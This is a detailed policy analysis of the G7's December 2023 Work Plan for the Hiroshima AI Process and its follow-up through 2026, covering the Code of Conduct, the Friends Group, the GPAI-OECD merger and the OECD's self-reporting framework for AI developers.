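# The G7's December 2023 Work Plan to Advance the Hiroshima AI Process

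## What the ministers agreed in December 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is the joint work of the Group of Seven (G7) on advanced artificial intelligence. It began in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group, and is named after the city where the leaders met that month. On 1 December 2023 the members' digital and technology ministers adopted a package of principles and guidance for those who build or use advanced AI, together with a plan for what the governments would do next. The plan, headed "Work Plan to advance Hiroshima AI Process", takes up fewer than 300 words, in paragraphs 8 to 12 of the ministers' statement from that day.

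The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part but is not counted as one of the seven. The group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). Its presidency passes to another member each year, and the country that holds it hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and pays for the work. Italy followed Japan in 2024, Canada and France came next, and the United States takes over in 2027. The presidency also sets the year's agenda, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* explains, so a project that one government starts depends on the next one's interest in it. The group also has no founding treaty, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)*.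 A G7 statement is therefore a political promise, and a member that ignores it breaks no law.

The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relies on other bodies, three of which appear in the Work Plan. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that issued AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was a group of governments and experts that ran applied AI projects. The OECD hosted GPAI and merged it with its own AI work in 2024.

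### From the Hiroshima summit to the December statement

In their summit communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) before the end of the year, with help from the OECD and GPAI. The leaders suggested copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, but did not mention a code of conduct.

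The G7 ministers' plans had become more ambitious by 7 September 2023, when they issued a statement listing ten possible principles for developers, promising a code and planning a "comprehensive policy framework" by December. On 30 October, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed eleven finished principles and a code based on them. The eleventh principle concerns data quality, personal data and intellectual property, on which the ministers had still been undecided in September. The leaders also instructed the ministers to complete the framework, and asked them for a work plan, by the end of the year.

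The ministers took 32 days to reach agreement. They met by video for two and a quarter hours on 1 December and spent part of that time on a separate subject, cross-border data flows, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The OECD and GPAI attended by invitation. The ministry's list of participants does not include UNESCO, although the Work Plan names it as a partner. The leaders, also meeting online, endorsed the framework and the Work Plan by name on 6 December. In their statement of that date, they looked forward to continuing "in accordance with the work plan developed by relevant Ministers". The plan now had the backing of heads of government but still had no legal force.

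### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

On 1 December, the ministers adopted the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which gathers what the governments had already produced, and the Work Plan, which covers future work. They called the Framework the "culmination" of their work under Japan's presidency. It has four parts: an OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and a programme of joint projects.

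OECD staff compiled the report, a stocktaking of generative AI, in July and August 2023 from the G7 members' input. The members' main worries included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. Their hopes included higher productivity, better healthcare and help with climate change.

The Code of Conduct is the most detailed part. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages of "voluntary guidance", meant to serve while governments work out more lasting rules. It has eleven actions, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, sort into three groups:

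- **Risk management and governance (actions 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 11).** Developers should test systems and reduce risks before and after release, watch for misuse, and publish their risk policies. They should also guard their systems against theft and insiders, help users recognise AI-generated content, and protect personal data and intellectual property.
- **Engagement with outsiders (actions 3 and 4).** Developers should report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
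- **Ethical and social aims (actions 8, 9 and 10).** Developers should give priority to safety research and to uses such as health, education and climate, and should help to write international technical standards.

Parts of the Code are specific. The risks to test for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). But the Code sets no pass mark for any test. Its actions apply "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, written within days of the Code's publication, Sanchez-Graells objected that it offers no method for ranking those risks. He also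 faulted the eleventh action for presenting data protection and intellectual property as good practice when they are already legal duties. The Code doesn't define an advanced AI system beyond phrases such as "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this is deliberate, so that the text can keep up with the technology. The lack of a definition also leaves each company to judge whether the Code applies to it.

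The Guiding Principles have the same eleven headings with far less detail. They addressed developers in October, and in December the ministers extended them to everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The ministers also added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and cooperation in spotting new risks. The fourth part of the Framework, project-based cooperation, covers joint work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, chiefly on disinformation and ways to label AI-generated content or trace its origin.

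### The Work Plan, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 8 contains most of the substance, under three items for "Italy's G7 presidency next year".

The ministers first plan to approach "partner governments" at international meetings to broaden support for the Guiding Principles and the Code. They don't name any countries or set a target number. Japan later followed up on this item by launching the Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporting governments, in May 2024.

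In the second item, the ministers call on developers to commit to the Code and promise to "develop proposal to introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms" so that these organisations "stay accountable". The Code, published a month earlier, already had an almost identical sentence, in which the governments "commit to develop proposals" for the same tools in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others. The December version refers to a single proposal, no longer names GPAI among the bodies to consult, and adds a rough date, Italy's 2024 G7 presidency. Neither version specifies who would do the monitoring or to whom companies would be accountable.

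The third item is to continue existing projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on disinformation, transparency and other problems of generative AI. The only project named is the Global Challenge, which tests ideas that promote trust and counter disinformation.

In paragraph 9 the ministers plan a website with news of policy "in relevant countries" and a list of organisations that commit to the Code. This is the most tangible promise in the plan, because anyone can check whether the site and the list exist. Several companies had already expressed support for the Code. The developer Inflection AI did so on the day the Code was published, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Anthropic, another developer, announced in November that it "supports" the Code and that the Code "will inform" its practices, as quoted in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). It is unclear whether such statements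 would qualify a company for the list, since the ministers didn't say what form a commitment should take and assigned nobody to check one.

In paragraph 10, the ministers say they are "dedicated to promoting" the results through dialogue with interested groups outside government, and they encourage the OECD to consider those results in its work on trustworthy AI and risk management. In paragraph 11, they seek closer coordination at the OECD, GPAI and the United Nations. Neither paragraph promises a specific product whose delivery could be checked.

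Paragraph 12 is a single sentence looking forward to work under the Italian presidency. This handover matters because the G7 has no secretariat, so no one would otherwise have been responsible for the work after 31 December. Italy did take it up, and at Trento in March 2024 the G7 ministers went beyond proposing monitoring tools and planned to "identify, develop, and introduce" them.

### How much the wording binds

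The Work Plan uses mostly noncommittal verbs, such as "plan", "encourage", "seek" and "look forward". The word "will" occurs once, in the sentence on monitoring, where the ministers say they will write a proposal. They could have kept that commitment without adopting the proposal.

The plan's only deadline is the Italian presidency, and the website omits it. The plan has no budget and puts no government or official in charge of any item. The ministers set no target for the number of supporting governments or committed companies, so no result could count as a shortfall. A company that signs up to the Code and then disregards it faces no consequence under the plan, not even removal from the list.

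The plan's looseness can be defended as necessary for agreement, because the signatories were far apart on regulation. The EU was negotiating the AI Act, a binding law, while the British government preferred general principles without new legislation. The ministers acknowledged in paragraph 3 that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". At the meeting, Japan's economy minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, spoke of balancing innovation with discipline and of making national frameworks work together, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Meeting Held* (2023). He did not propose a common rulebook. To agree on a stricter plan, the ministers would have had to settle which companies it covered, who would inspect them and under whose law, and eight parties seem unlikely to have managed that in a month.

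Voluntary codes can also have effects beyond what they require. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that companies may adopt such a code in anticipation of regulation, that private contracts may refer to it, and that courts may consider it when deciding liability. There is also some early evidence that the Code influenced legislation. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a spring 2024 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that members of the European Parliament credit the Code with directly inspiring some sections of the AI Act. This claim deserves some caution because the Japanese government funded the paper and the claim is based on conversations with people involved in the work.

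The same CSIS paper also supports the opposite view. It describes the Code's eleven actions as "too vague" for developers to sign up to or carry out without further specification. Sanchez-Graells found it striking that the EU and the UK could both support the October texts despite nearly opposite policies, and he suspected that the texts left very wide room for manoeuvre. His point applies even more to the Work Plan, which is looser than the Code. A government commits to little by signing a text that requires only what it was already doing. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics have long complained of the G7's weak follow-through. Weak follow-through on the Work Plan would be hard to detect because the plan has no targets.

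The defence of the loose wording is persuasive for December 2023 but weaker for every year after it. Such wording was probably all that could be agreed in the time available, but it was tolerable only if somebody tightened it later. Monitoring is the only item in the Work Plan that could do that, because it could show whether a company that endorsed the Code had changed anything. Outreach and publicity could spread the Code more widely but not make it firmer.

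Without the courtesies, the plan comes down to seven promises. For most of them the literal wording sets a very low bar.

| Paragraph | Promise | The least that would satisfy the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8(i) | Broaden support among other governments | A few new supporters |
| 8(ii) | Press developers to commit to the Code | Further appeals, whatever the response |
| 8(ii) | Develop a proposal for monitoring tools | A written proposal, even if no tool follows |
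| 8(iii) | Continue projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO | Some joint work on disinformation or transparency |
| 9 | Launch a website | A site with policy news and a list of committed organisations |
| 10 | Promote the results and encourage the OECD to consider them | Meetings with outside groups and a request to the OECD |
| 11 | Coordinate at the OECD, GPAI and the United Nations | Closer contact among members in those bodies |

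## Outreach to other governments and joint projects

Japan recruited far more supporters than the Work Plan's promise of outreach required. On 2 May 2024, after Italy had taken over the G7 presidency, Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. The group started with 49 countries and regions, according to *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan has led the group since then, publishing its membership list and hosting both in-person meetings.

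### What members of the Friends Group agree to

Kishida argued in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* that AI affects all of humanity, so many countries should share an understanding of how to develop and use it. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports that he also said members would work with Japan to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code. Japan usually describes the group in weaker terms, as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also called the framework "a voluntary set of principles" in *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*.

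None of these descriptions includes a duty to pass laws, report on progress or contribute money. It is also unclear how a government would implement the Code, since its eleven actions are addressed to companies. A government could recommend them, refer to them in its own guidance or write them into law. Each member can decide which of these to do, if any, without losing its membership.

### Who has joined and who has not

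The group grew by about a third in its first two years. The 2024 dates below come from the ministry's *News & Updates* page. The later totals come from its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026) and *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

| Date | Countries and regions | New members |
|---|---|---|
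| 2 May 2024 | 49 | Founding members |
| 2 December 2024 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam |
| 29 October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| End of December 2025 | 60 | The Philippines and one other |
| 16 March 2026 | 66 | Six others |

Peru and Switzerland were not on the October 2025 list but sent ministers to the March 2026 meeting, so they are probably among the latest to join.

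At its launch the group consisted largely of OECD members. Taking the nine later arrivals off the October 2025 list leaves 48 founding countries and the European Union, and 36 of those countries belong to the OECD. Most OECD governments had already accepted the OECD's AI principles, on which the Hiroshima texts build, so joining required very little of them. The later growth is more impressive as outreach, because Israel is the only OECD member among the nine countries that joined between the launch and October 2025. The clearest gains are in Southeast Asia, where the group grew from three members at the launch to nine of the eleven countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) by the end of 2025.

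European countries still make up more than half of the October 2025 list, with 31 of the 57, including all 27 EU members. Latin America has five and Africa has three: Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria.

Among the major AI powers, the United States and India are members of the Friends Group. China and Russia were not on the October 2025 list, and Brazil attended the March 2026 meeting only as an observer. China's absence matters most, because the Code is meant for developers and Chinese companies are the main rivals to American ones. China does back some international texts on AI, and was one of 123 countries that co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes in *AI Diplomacy*. Form of government doesn't seem to be the barrier to joining either. Viet Nam and Laos, both one-party states, have joined since December 2023,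 when the G7 ministers presented their framework as proof that democracies could lead on AI.

Japan actively recruits for the group. In March 2026 its foreign ministry brought AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan for a week that began just before the group's meeting. The ministry says it wants to manage the risks of AI while "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". This commercial motive may help explain why Japan kept investing in the group after its G7 presidency ended. The outreach therefore depends heavily on one government's interests.

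Members participate unevenly. They hold regular online meetings and meet in person about once a year, but only 34 of the 66 sent anyone to the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, even though the OECD and the World Bank co-hosted it. Japan was the only G7 member among the nine countries represented at ministerial level.

### The Partners' Community

Japan launched the Partners' Community in February 2025, at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting. It is open to companies, international organisations and other bodies, and supports the Friends Group's activities. It began with 16 organisations, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit that joined the community later that year. The first members included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, several large Japanese companies, the OECD and the World Bank. Ten more organisations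 had joined by October 2025, including Anthropic and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and by March 2026 there were 38 members.

Partners attend more reliably than governments do. At the March 2026 meeting, 32 of the 38 partners took part. But joining as a partner is different from committing to the Code of Conduct, and many partners, such as Japan's development agency and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, don't develop advanced AI. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of how many developers apply the Code.

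Members are not necessarily satisfied with the process. In a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, CAIDP called the Hiroshima AI Process "critical progress" but warned that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.

### The Action Plan of March 2026

At the end of the Tokyo meeting, the group announced a programme of voluntary activities for the coming year. *Action Plan 2026* (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) has two parts, one on governing AI and one on using it. An annex describes the contributions of 20 members and partners.

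One of the more substantial items is a comparison, led by Japan and Singapore, of the Code of Conduct with ASEAN's guide to governing generative AI. Such a comparison matches each action in one text with the nearest recommendation in the other to show the gaps. A company working in both Japan and Southeast Asia could then see which of its existing practices satisfy both texts and where it needs to do more. The aim is modest but useful, since neither side has to change its text.

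However, ASEAN's digital ministers and Japan had already agreed to the idea in Hanoi on 15 January, in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026). The work belongs to an ASEAN working group that Singapore chairs, and it could have gone ahead without the Friends Group. Japan and Singapore do not appear to have published the result yet.

Thailand contributed a workshop in Bangkok, held with the OECD and the British and Japanese foreign ministries. It was the second workshop on the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, after one in August 2025. The toolkit helps governments map their existing AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from other countries. Officials were to test a prototype, and the OECD was to collect suggestions from the region.

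This item led to further work, including a second workshop in spring 2026, which Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues describe in *From dialogue to delivery* (2026). Participants asked how the toolkit could help ministries coordinate and how they could adapt it to national conditions. They also wanted help setting priorities and finding gaps. Russo and colleagues conclude that the hard part now is putting principles into practice. However, the toolkit is based mainly on the OECD's own AI principles and only secondarily on the Hiroshima texts.

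Much of the rest of the Action Plan is a catalogue of what partners were doing anyway. The table shows some typical entries.

| Activity | Who leads it | How new it was in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the Code with ASEAN's guide | Japan and Singapore | Joint work, agreed in January 2026 |
| Second Bangkok workshop on the OECD toolkit | Thailand, with the OECD, Japan and the UK | Joint work, continuing a 2025 series |
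| AI Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members | World Bank and Japan | Joint work, announced at the meeting |
| Workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI | SaferAI, a European non-profit | Planned event by one partner |
| Website of safety test results and data on AI use | Anthropic | Already running |
| More than 40 "transparency cards" on AI features in its products | Autodesk, a design software company | Already running |
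| Information website on AI security | KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company | Already running |

The UNDP's entry is the most ambitious, a plan to raise $10 billion and "unlock 40 million jobs" by 2035. A development programme that large clearly did not result from a two-day meeting in Tokyo.

Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only national governments that lead any part of the plan. Egypt's ministry is one of 13 bodies offering seminars or roundtables. Fayston Preparatory School has a larger role than most governments because it is one of three leaders of the study of how different governance frameworks fit together. The school intends to compare the OECD's questionnaire for AI developers with the rules that schools and accreditation bodies use.

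The G7 still considers the plan a success. The members' digital ministers welcomed the plan and the group's expansion at their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, according to the Japanese ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Japan's representative called for more developing countries to join.

### Has membership changed any government's rules?

There is little evidence that membership in the Friends Group has changed governments' policies, and the best documented case is Japan itself. Two Japanese ministries publish guidelines for businesses that develop, supply or use AI, which they revised in March 2026. *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter on international strategy in the communications ministry's annual white paper, attributes the revision to international discussions such as the Hiroshima AI Process, the spread of AI agents, and a Japanese AI law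 that came fully into force in September 2025. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process and would probably have followed its own initiative without a Friends Group, so its case is weak evidence of how membership affects other governments.

In the January 2026 statement, ASEAN and Japan committed to strengthening the safety of AI systems on the basis of several texts, including the Code, and to cooperating on legal and regulatory frameworks. The Code could therefore influence national rules in Southeast Asia. But the ministers listed it alongside ASEAN's own guides and a United Nations resolution, and much of the advice in such documents overlaps. If Malaysia or Viet Nam later requires companies to test their models before release, it will be difficult to tell which text prompted the rule, or whether the government would have acted without any of them.

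Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes implementation of the principles and the Code as already "expanding beyond the G7" into the Global South, but gives no example of a changed law or policy. The claim that the Code influenced the EU's AI Act doesn't support this description, because EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, months before the Friends Group existed.

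For now, the group works mainly as a place to exchange experience. Two years may be too short a time for new laws, and officials who meet regularly, at events such as the Bangkok workshops, may come to regulate in compatible ways.

### The Global Challenge and the older partnerships

The ministers' promise of joint projects covered a narrower subject than their outreach, and the only project they named was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI. The OECD, GPAI and UNESCO were organising it with other partners. The ministers said it would put forward new ideas and then test them. Neither the Friends Group's Action Plan for 2026 nor Japan's summary of the G7 ministers' meeting that May mentions the Challenge. This suggests that it is no longer central to the Hiroshima AI Process, but doesn't settle whether any of the ideas proved useful, because its organisers answer to neither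 group.

In the annex to their statement, the ministers also listed two partnerships that they planned to "promote and deepen". One was for joint research by the United States and the EU on AI and computing for the public good. The other brought together the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada as aid donors to support the use of AI in developing countries. Both were already under way and neither included all the G7 members, so the Work Plan would deserve limited credit for any later success. The 2026 Action Plan includes neither partnership.

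### Provenance and labels

The ministers expected the joint projects to help evaluate two technologies. The first is content authentication and provenance, which lets people find out where an image, video or text came from. In a typical system, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file stating who made it and how it has changed. A viewer's software then checks the signature. The second is labelling, which tells people that AI generated the content, for example through a visible notice.

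A provenance record can show that a photograph is authentic, while a label warns that a picture is synthetic. Both depend on cooperation, since someone who wants to deceive can strip out the record or leave off the label. An evaluation would have to measure how often the records and labels survive copying and editing, and whether people notice and understand them.

The follow-up on record falls short of that. Adobe proposed a seminar for the second half of 2026 on practical uses of and experience with Content Credentials, a provenance system that it promotes together with Microsoft and camera makers such as Sony, Nikon and Canon. A company's presentation of its own system may encourage others to adopt it, but it is no substitute for an independent test. Work on a related problem, detecting synthetic content, was still at the discussion stage in May 2026, two and a half years after the Work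 Plan, when the G7 ministers confirmed that expert discussions would continue. Unlike the other two approaches, detection doesn't rely on the creator's cooperation.

### The Tokyo centre and the merger of GPAI with the OECD's work

The most tangible product of the promise is a GPAI expert support centre in Tokyo. Japan proposed it in December 2023 as the third such centre, after Montreal and Paris, and GPAI's ministerial council agreed. It opened on 1 July 2024 inside the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese research institute. It was set up to support research in line with the Hiroshima principles and Code, and projects that give policymakers evidence about generative AI. These details come from the centre's own account in the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*.

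GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in the same month. *Advancing human-centric AI*, the organisers' article on the OECD's AI website, describes the two as "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated" before then. The merged partnership kept the GPAI name, is based at the OECD and gives all GPAI members an equal footing. It has a single community of experts, which includes the three centres.

The merger changed who can keep the ministers' promise, because it combined two of the three partners named in the Work Plan, the OECD and GPAI. The OECD now provides the policy side, while the centres in Tokyo, Montreal and Paris organise "GPAI-associated" projects. This should help project results reach governments, but it also leaves much of the practical work with institutions in three G7 countries. UNESCO, the remaining partner, was not on the October 2025 list of the Partners' Community and leads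 nothing in the Action Plan.

The Tokyo centre's first project was a workshop it ran with the other two centres on 28 and 29 May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 137 of them in person, and 44% of participants came from government agencies. The organisers split them into 12 groups to design future projects on four themes: AI in the Global South, the fit between governance frameworks, AI for many languages and cultures, and open-source AI.

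The groups produced a set of proposals. One suggested a "dynamic mapping" of governance frameworks, which would break down the OECD principles, the Hiroshima texts, American and EU guidance and technical standards into individual measures and show where they agree or conflict. Users would then try out the map in simulated exercises. Another group proposed a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and tests of whether AI systems respect different cultures. A third wanted laboratories where people in developing countries could try out AI and share what worked. The open-source group planned to survey existing safety tools and identify gaps.

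The centres reported these ideas to GPAI's plenary meeting in June 2025. According to *Advancing human-centric AI*, several were to contribute to later work, including the OECD toolkit that officials went on to test in Bangkok. The mapping proposal resembles the comparison that Japan and Singapore later took on, which covers far fewer texts.

The proposals are sensible, but they have moved away from what the ministers promised. None of the workshop's four themes was disinformation, provenance or labelling. The centres' main project in the 2026 Action Plan is even further from that promise. They intend to help set up communities in the Global South where students would analyse AI and its effects on society.

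## How the monitoring promise became a reporting framework

In December 2023 the ministers promised only a proposal for monitoring how developers apply the Code of Conduct. By February 2025 the G7 had gone further than the Work Plan required and launched the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe their own practices. This is a mild form of monitoring, because the OECD, which runs the questionnaire, doesn't check whether the answers are true.

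### From Trento to the launch

At Trento in March 2024, the ministers began planning to introduce the monitoring tools they had proposed. In an annex to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they gave the tools a further purpose, to "understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". This is hard to do because it requires evidence of what companies would have done without the Code.

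At Trento, the ministers limited monitoring to organisations that commit to the Code "on a voluntary basis", so a developer could avoid monitoring by not signing up. The December text was less explicit about this limit.

Neither text specified what the tools would be. By June the G7 leaders had settled on one, and in their communiqué from the Apulia summit, which the OECD quotes in its invitation to the pilot, they welcomed "the development of a reporting framework for monitoring" the Code. Such a framework depends on what companies choose to disclose, whereas in an audit or inspection an outsider examines the evidence.

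A G7 working group oversaw the drafting, with support from the OECD and advice from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes. Leading AI developers were among the advisers, as the OECD (2024) noted when it announced the pilot. Their involvement probably made the questions more practical and the companies more willing to respond. It also gave the companies some influence over the questions they would later answer.

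The OECD tested the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start, but this is almost certainly an error, because the pilot's web page, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct*, and the ministers' October joint statement both give 19 July.

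Twenty organisations in ten countries took part. Five of the countries were G7 members (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the others were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisation from Italy took part, although Italy was leading the work. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consulting firms that audit AI.

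The OECD kept the pilot answers confidential and summarised the feedback in the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Fourteen organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Four worried about having to publish sensitive information, and participants suggested a choice between full disclosure and aggregate results.

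The G7 didn't accept all of this advice. The OECD publishes every report in full, and organisations can't choose to appear only in aggregate. The first version of the framework also had no page limits, as *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out. The first question still uses the term "unreasonable risks", and each organisation has to explain how it defines them.

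The ministers discussed the pilot at Cernobbio on 15 October 2024. In their joint statement (G7, 2024), they aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year and planned a "brand" to identify participating organisations. The G7 agreed on the questionnaire and the basic operating rules at the end of 2024, according to a guide for prospective participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The OECD had also hoped to launch the framework by then, but opened it on 7 February 2025, early in Canada's presidency.

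At the launch, the OECD (2025) announced that thirteen companies had already pledged to report. Seven were Japanese and six were American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. None were European. The OECD invited the first reports by 15 April and has accepted others at any time since.

### Who can report, and on what

An organisation can report if it is in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The rules set no minimum size and do not limit participation to companies at the technical frontier. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. That covers almost any AI, including a spam filter. This helps explain how Fayston Preparatory School could report alongside OpenAI.

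The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The first six sections each cover several of the Code's eleven actions, and the last covers one.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code | Example of what the OECD asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Tests before a system leaves development |
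| 2. Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| 3. Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Published reports on what systems can and cannot do |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sharing of information about incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content |
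| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Research on security, bias and robustness |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Support for digital literacy |

The questions cover all eleven actions, but unevenly. Technical standards (action 10) come up in five sections, while the public reporting of capabilities and limitations (action 3) comes up in one. Because the OECD arranged the questions by theme, a reader who wants to know how a company applies a particular action may have to combine answers from several sections. Some questions also have several parts. One on security has five, ranging from access to model weights to the detection of insider threats.

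About half of the questions begin with "how" or "what". Most of the others are about whether an organisation follows some practice, with room to explain. A company can therefore describe an unusual practice in its own terms, but it doesn't have to meet any threshold. The OECD estimates in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That is very little time for a large developer, unless it has already documented its practices elsewhere.

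Organisations must answer every question, declare that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. Between reports, the OECD can ask for additional submissions or for supporting information that it doesn't publish.

### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

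The Code's first action, on identifying and reducing risks, shows how little this covers. For this action, the OECD first asks how an organisation defines or classifies different types of risk. OpenAI answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by referring to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to rate both a model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards. It requires safeguards for any model whose capability rates as "High".

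This shows that OpenAI has a method and roughly how it works. The OECD checks that the company answered the question and that any links open. These checks don't establish whether OpenAI's threshold for "High" is appropriate or whether it rated a particular model correctly.

An organisation can also submit a complete report without following the Code. The OECD's question on content provenance (action 7) asks whether an organisation uses labels, watermarks or ways to detect AI-generated content and, "If yes, how?" A company that uses none of them can answer no. Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", and the OECD published their reports.

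The OECD lists organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Brand, the label that the ministers planned at Cernobbio. It states that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or AI systems, or certify that the organisation complies with the Code.

### When an organisation can lose its place

The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand's web page on any of four grounds:

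- It is not in an eligible country.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It fails to respond in time to a request for additional submissions.
- It acted out of line with its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

The last ground adds a penalty that the Work Plan lacked, but the OECD has no obvious way to apply it. Its staff don't verify what companies report, so the OECD would probably have to rely on journalists, regulators, courts or whistleblowers to discover a false statement or a broken promise. The published rules don't specify who would make such a finding, what evidence it would take or how an outsider could complain. Even then, removal would be awkward to explain, since the OECD never vouched for the company's conduct.

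There is no sign that the OECD has removed anyone. All 25 organisations that reported in 2025 were still on its public list of reports at the end of November 2026. The dates on the list show that nine of them, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had filed nothing for more than a year, which is a ground for removal. The list may partly serve as an archive, so an old report might stay up after its author loses the brand, but the OECD doesn't mark any of the nine as lapsed. It may also be giving them time to move to the new questionnaire, which five of the nine pledged in May 2026 to use.

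### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris. Some organisations had told the OECD that they didn't know whether to answer the first version for the whole company or for a particular system, or whether to write as a developer or as a user of AI. Bogen and colleagues concluded that the open format let very different organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. In February 2026 the GPAI council, made up of ministers and senior officials, listed among its key projects a framework that was more accessible and usable, with wider scope and participation (GPAI, 2026).

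The new version keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions. Organisations used to write nearly all their answers themselves, but now they choose from set answers and add text. The questionnaire also distinguishes between model developers, application developers (who build products) and deployers (who put AI systems to use) (OECD, 2026). Each organisation can focus on the questions that matter for its role. The OECD also updated the questionnaire to account for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Organisations can now show which tools they use to make AI trustworthy by referring to entries in an OECD catalogue.

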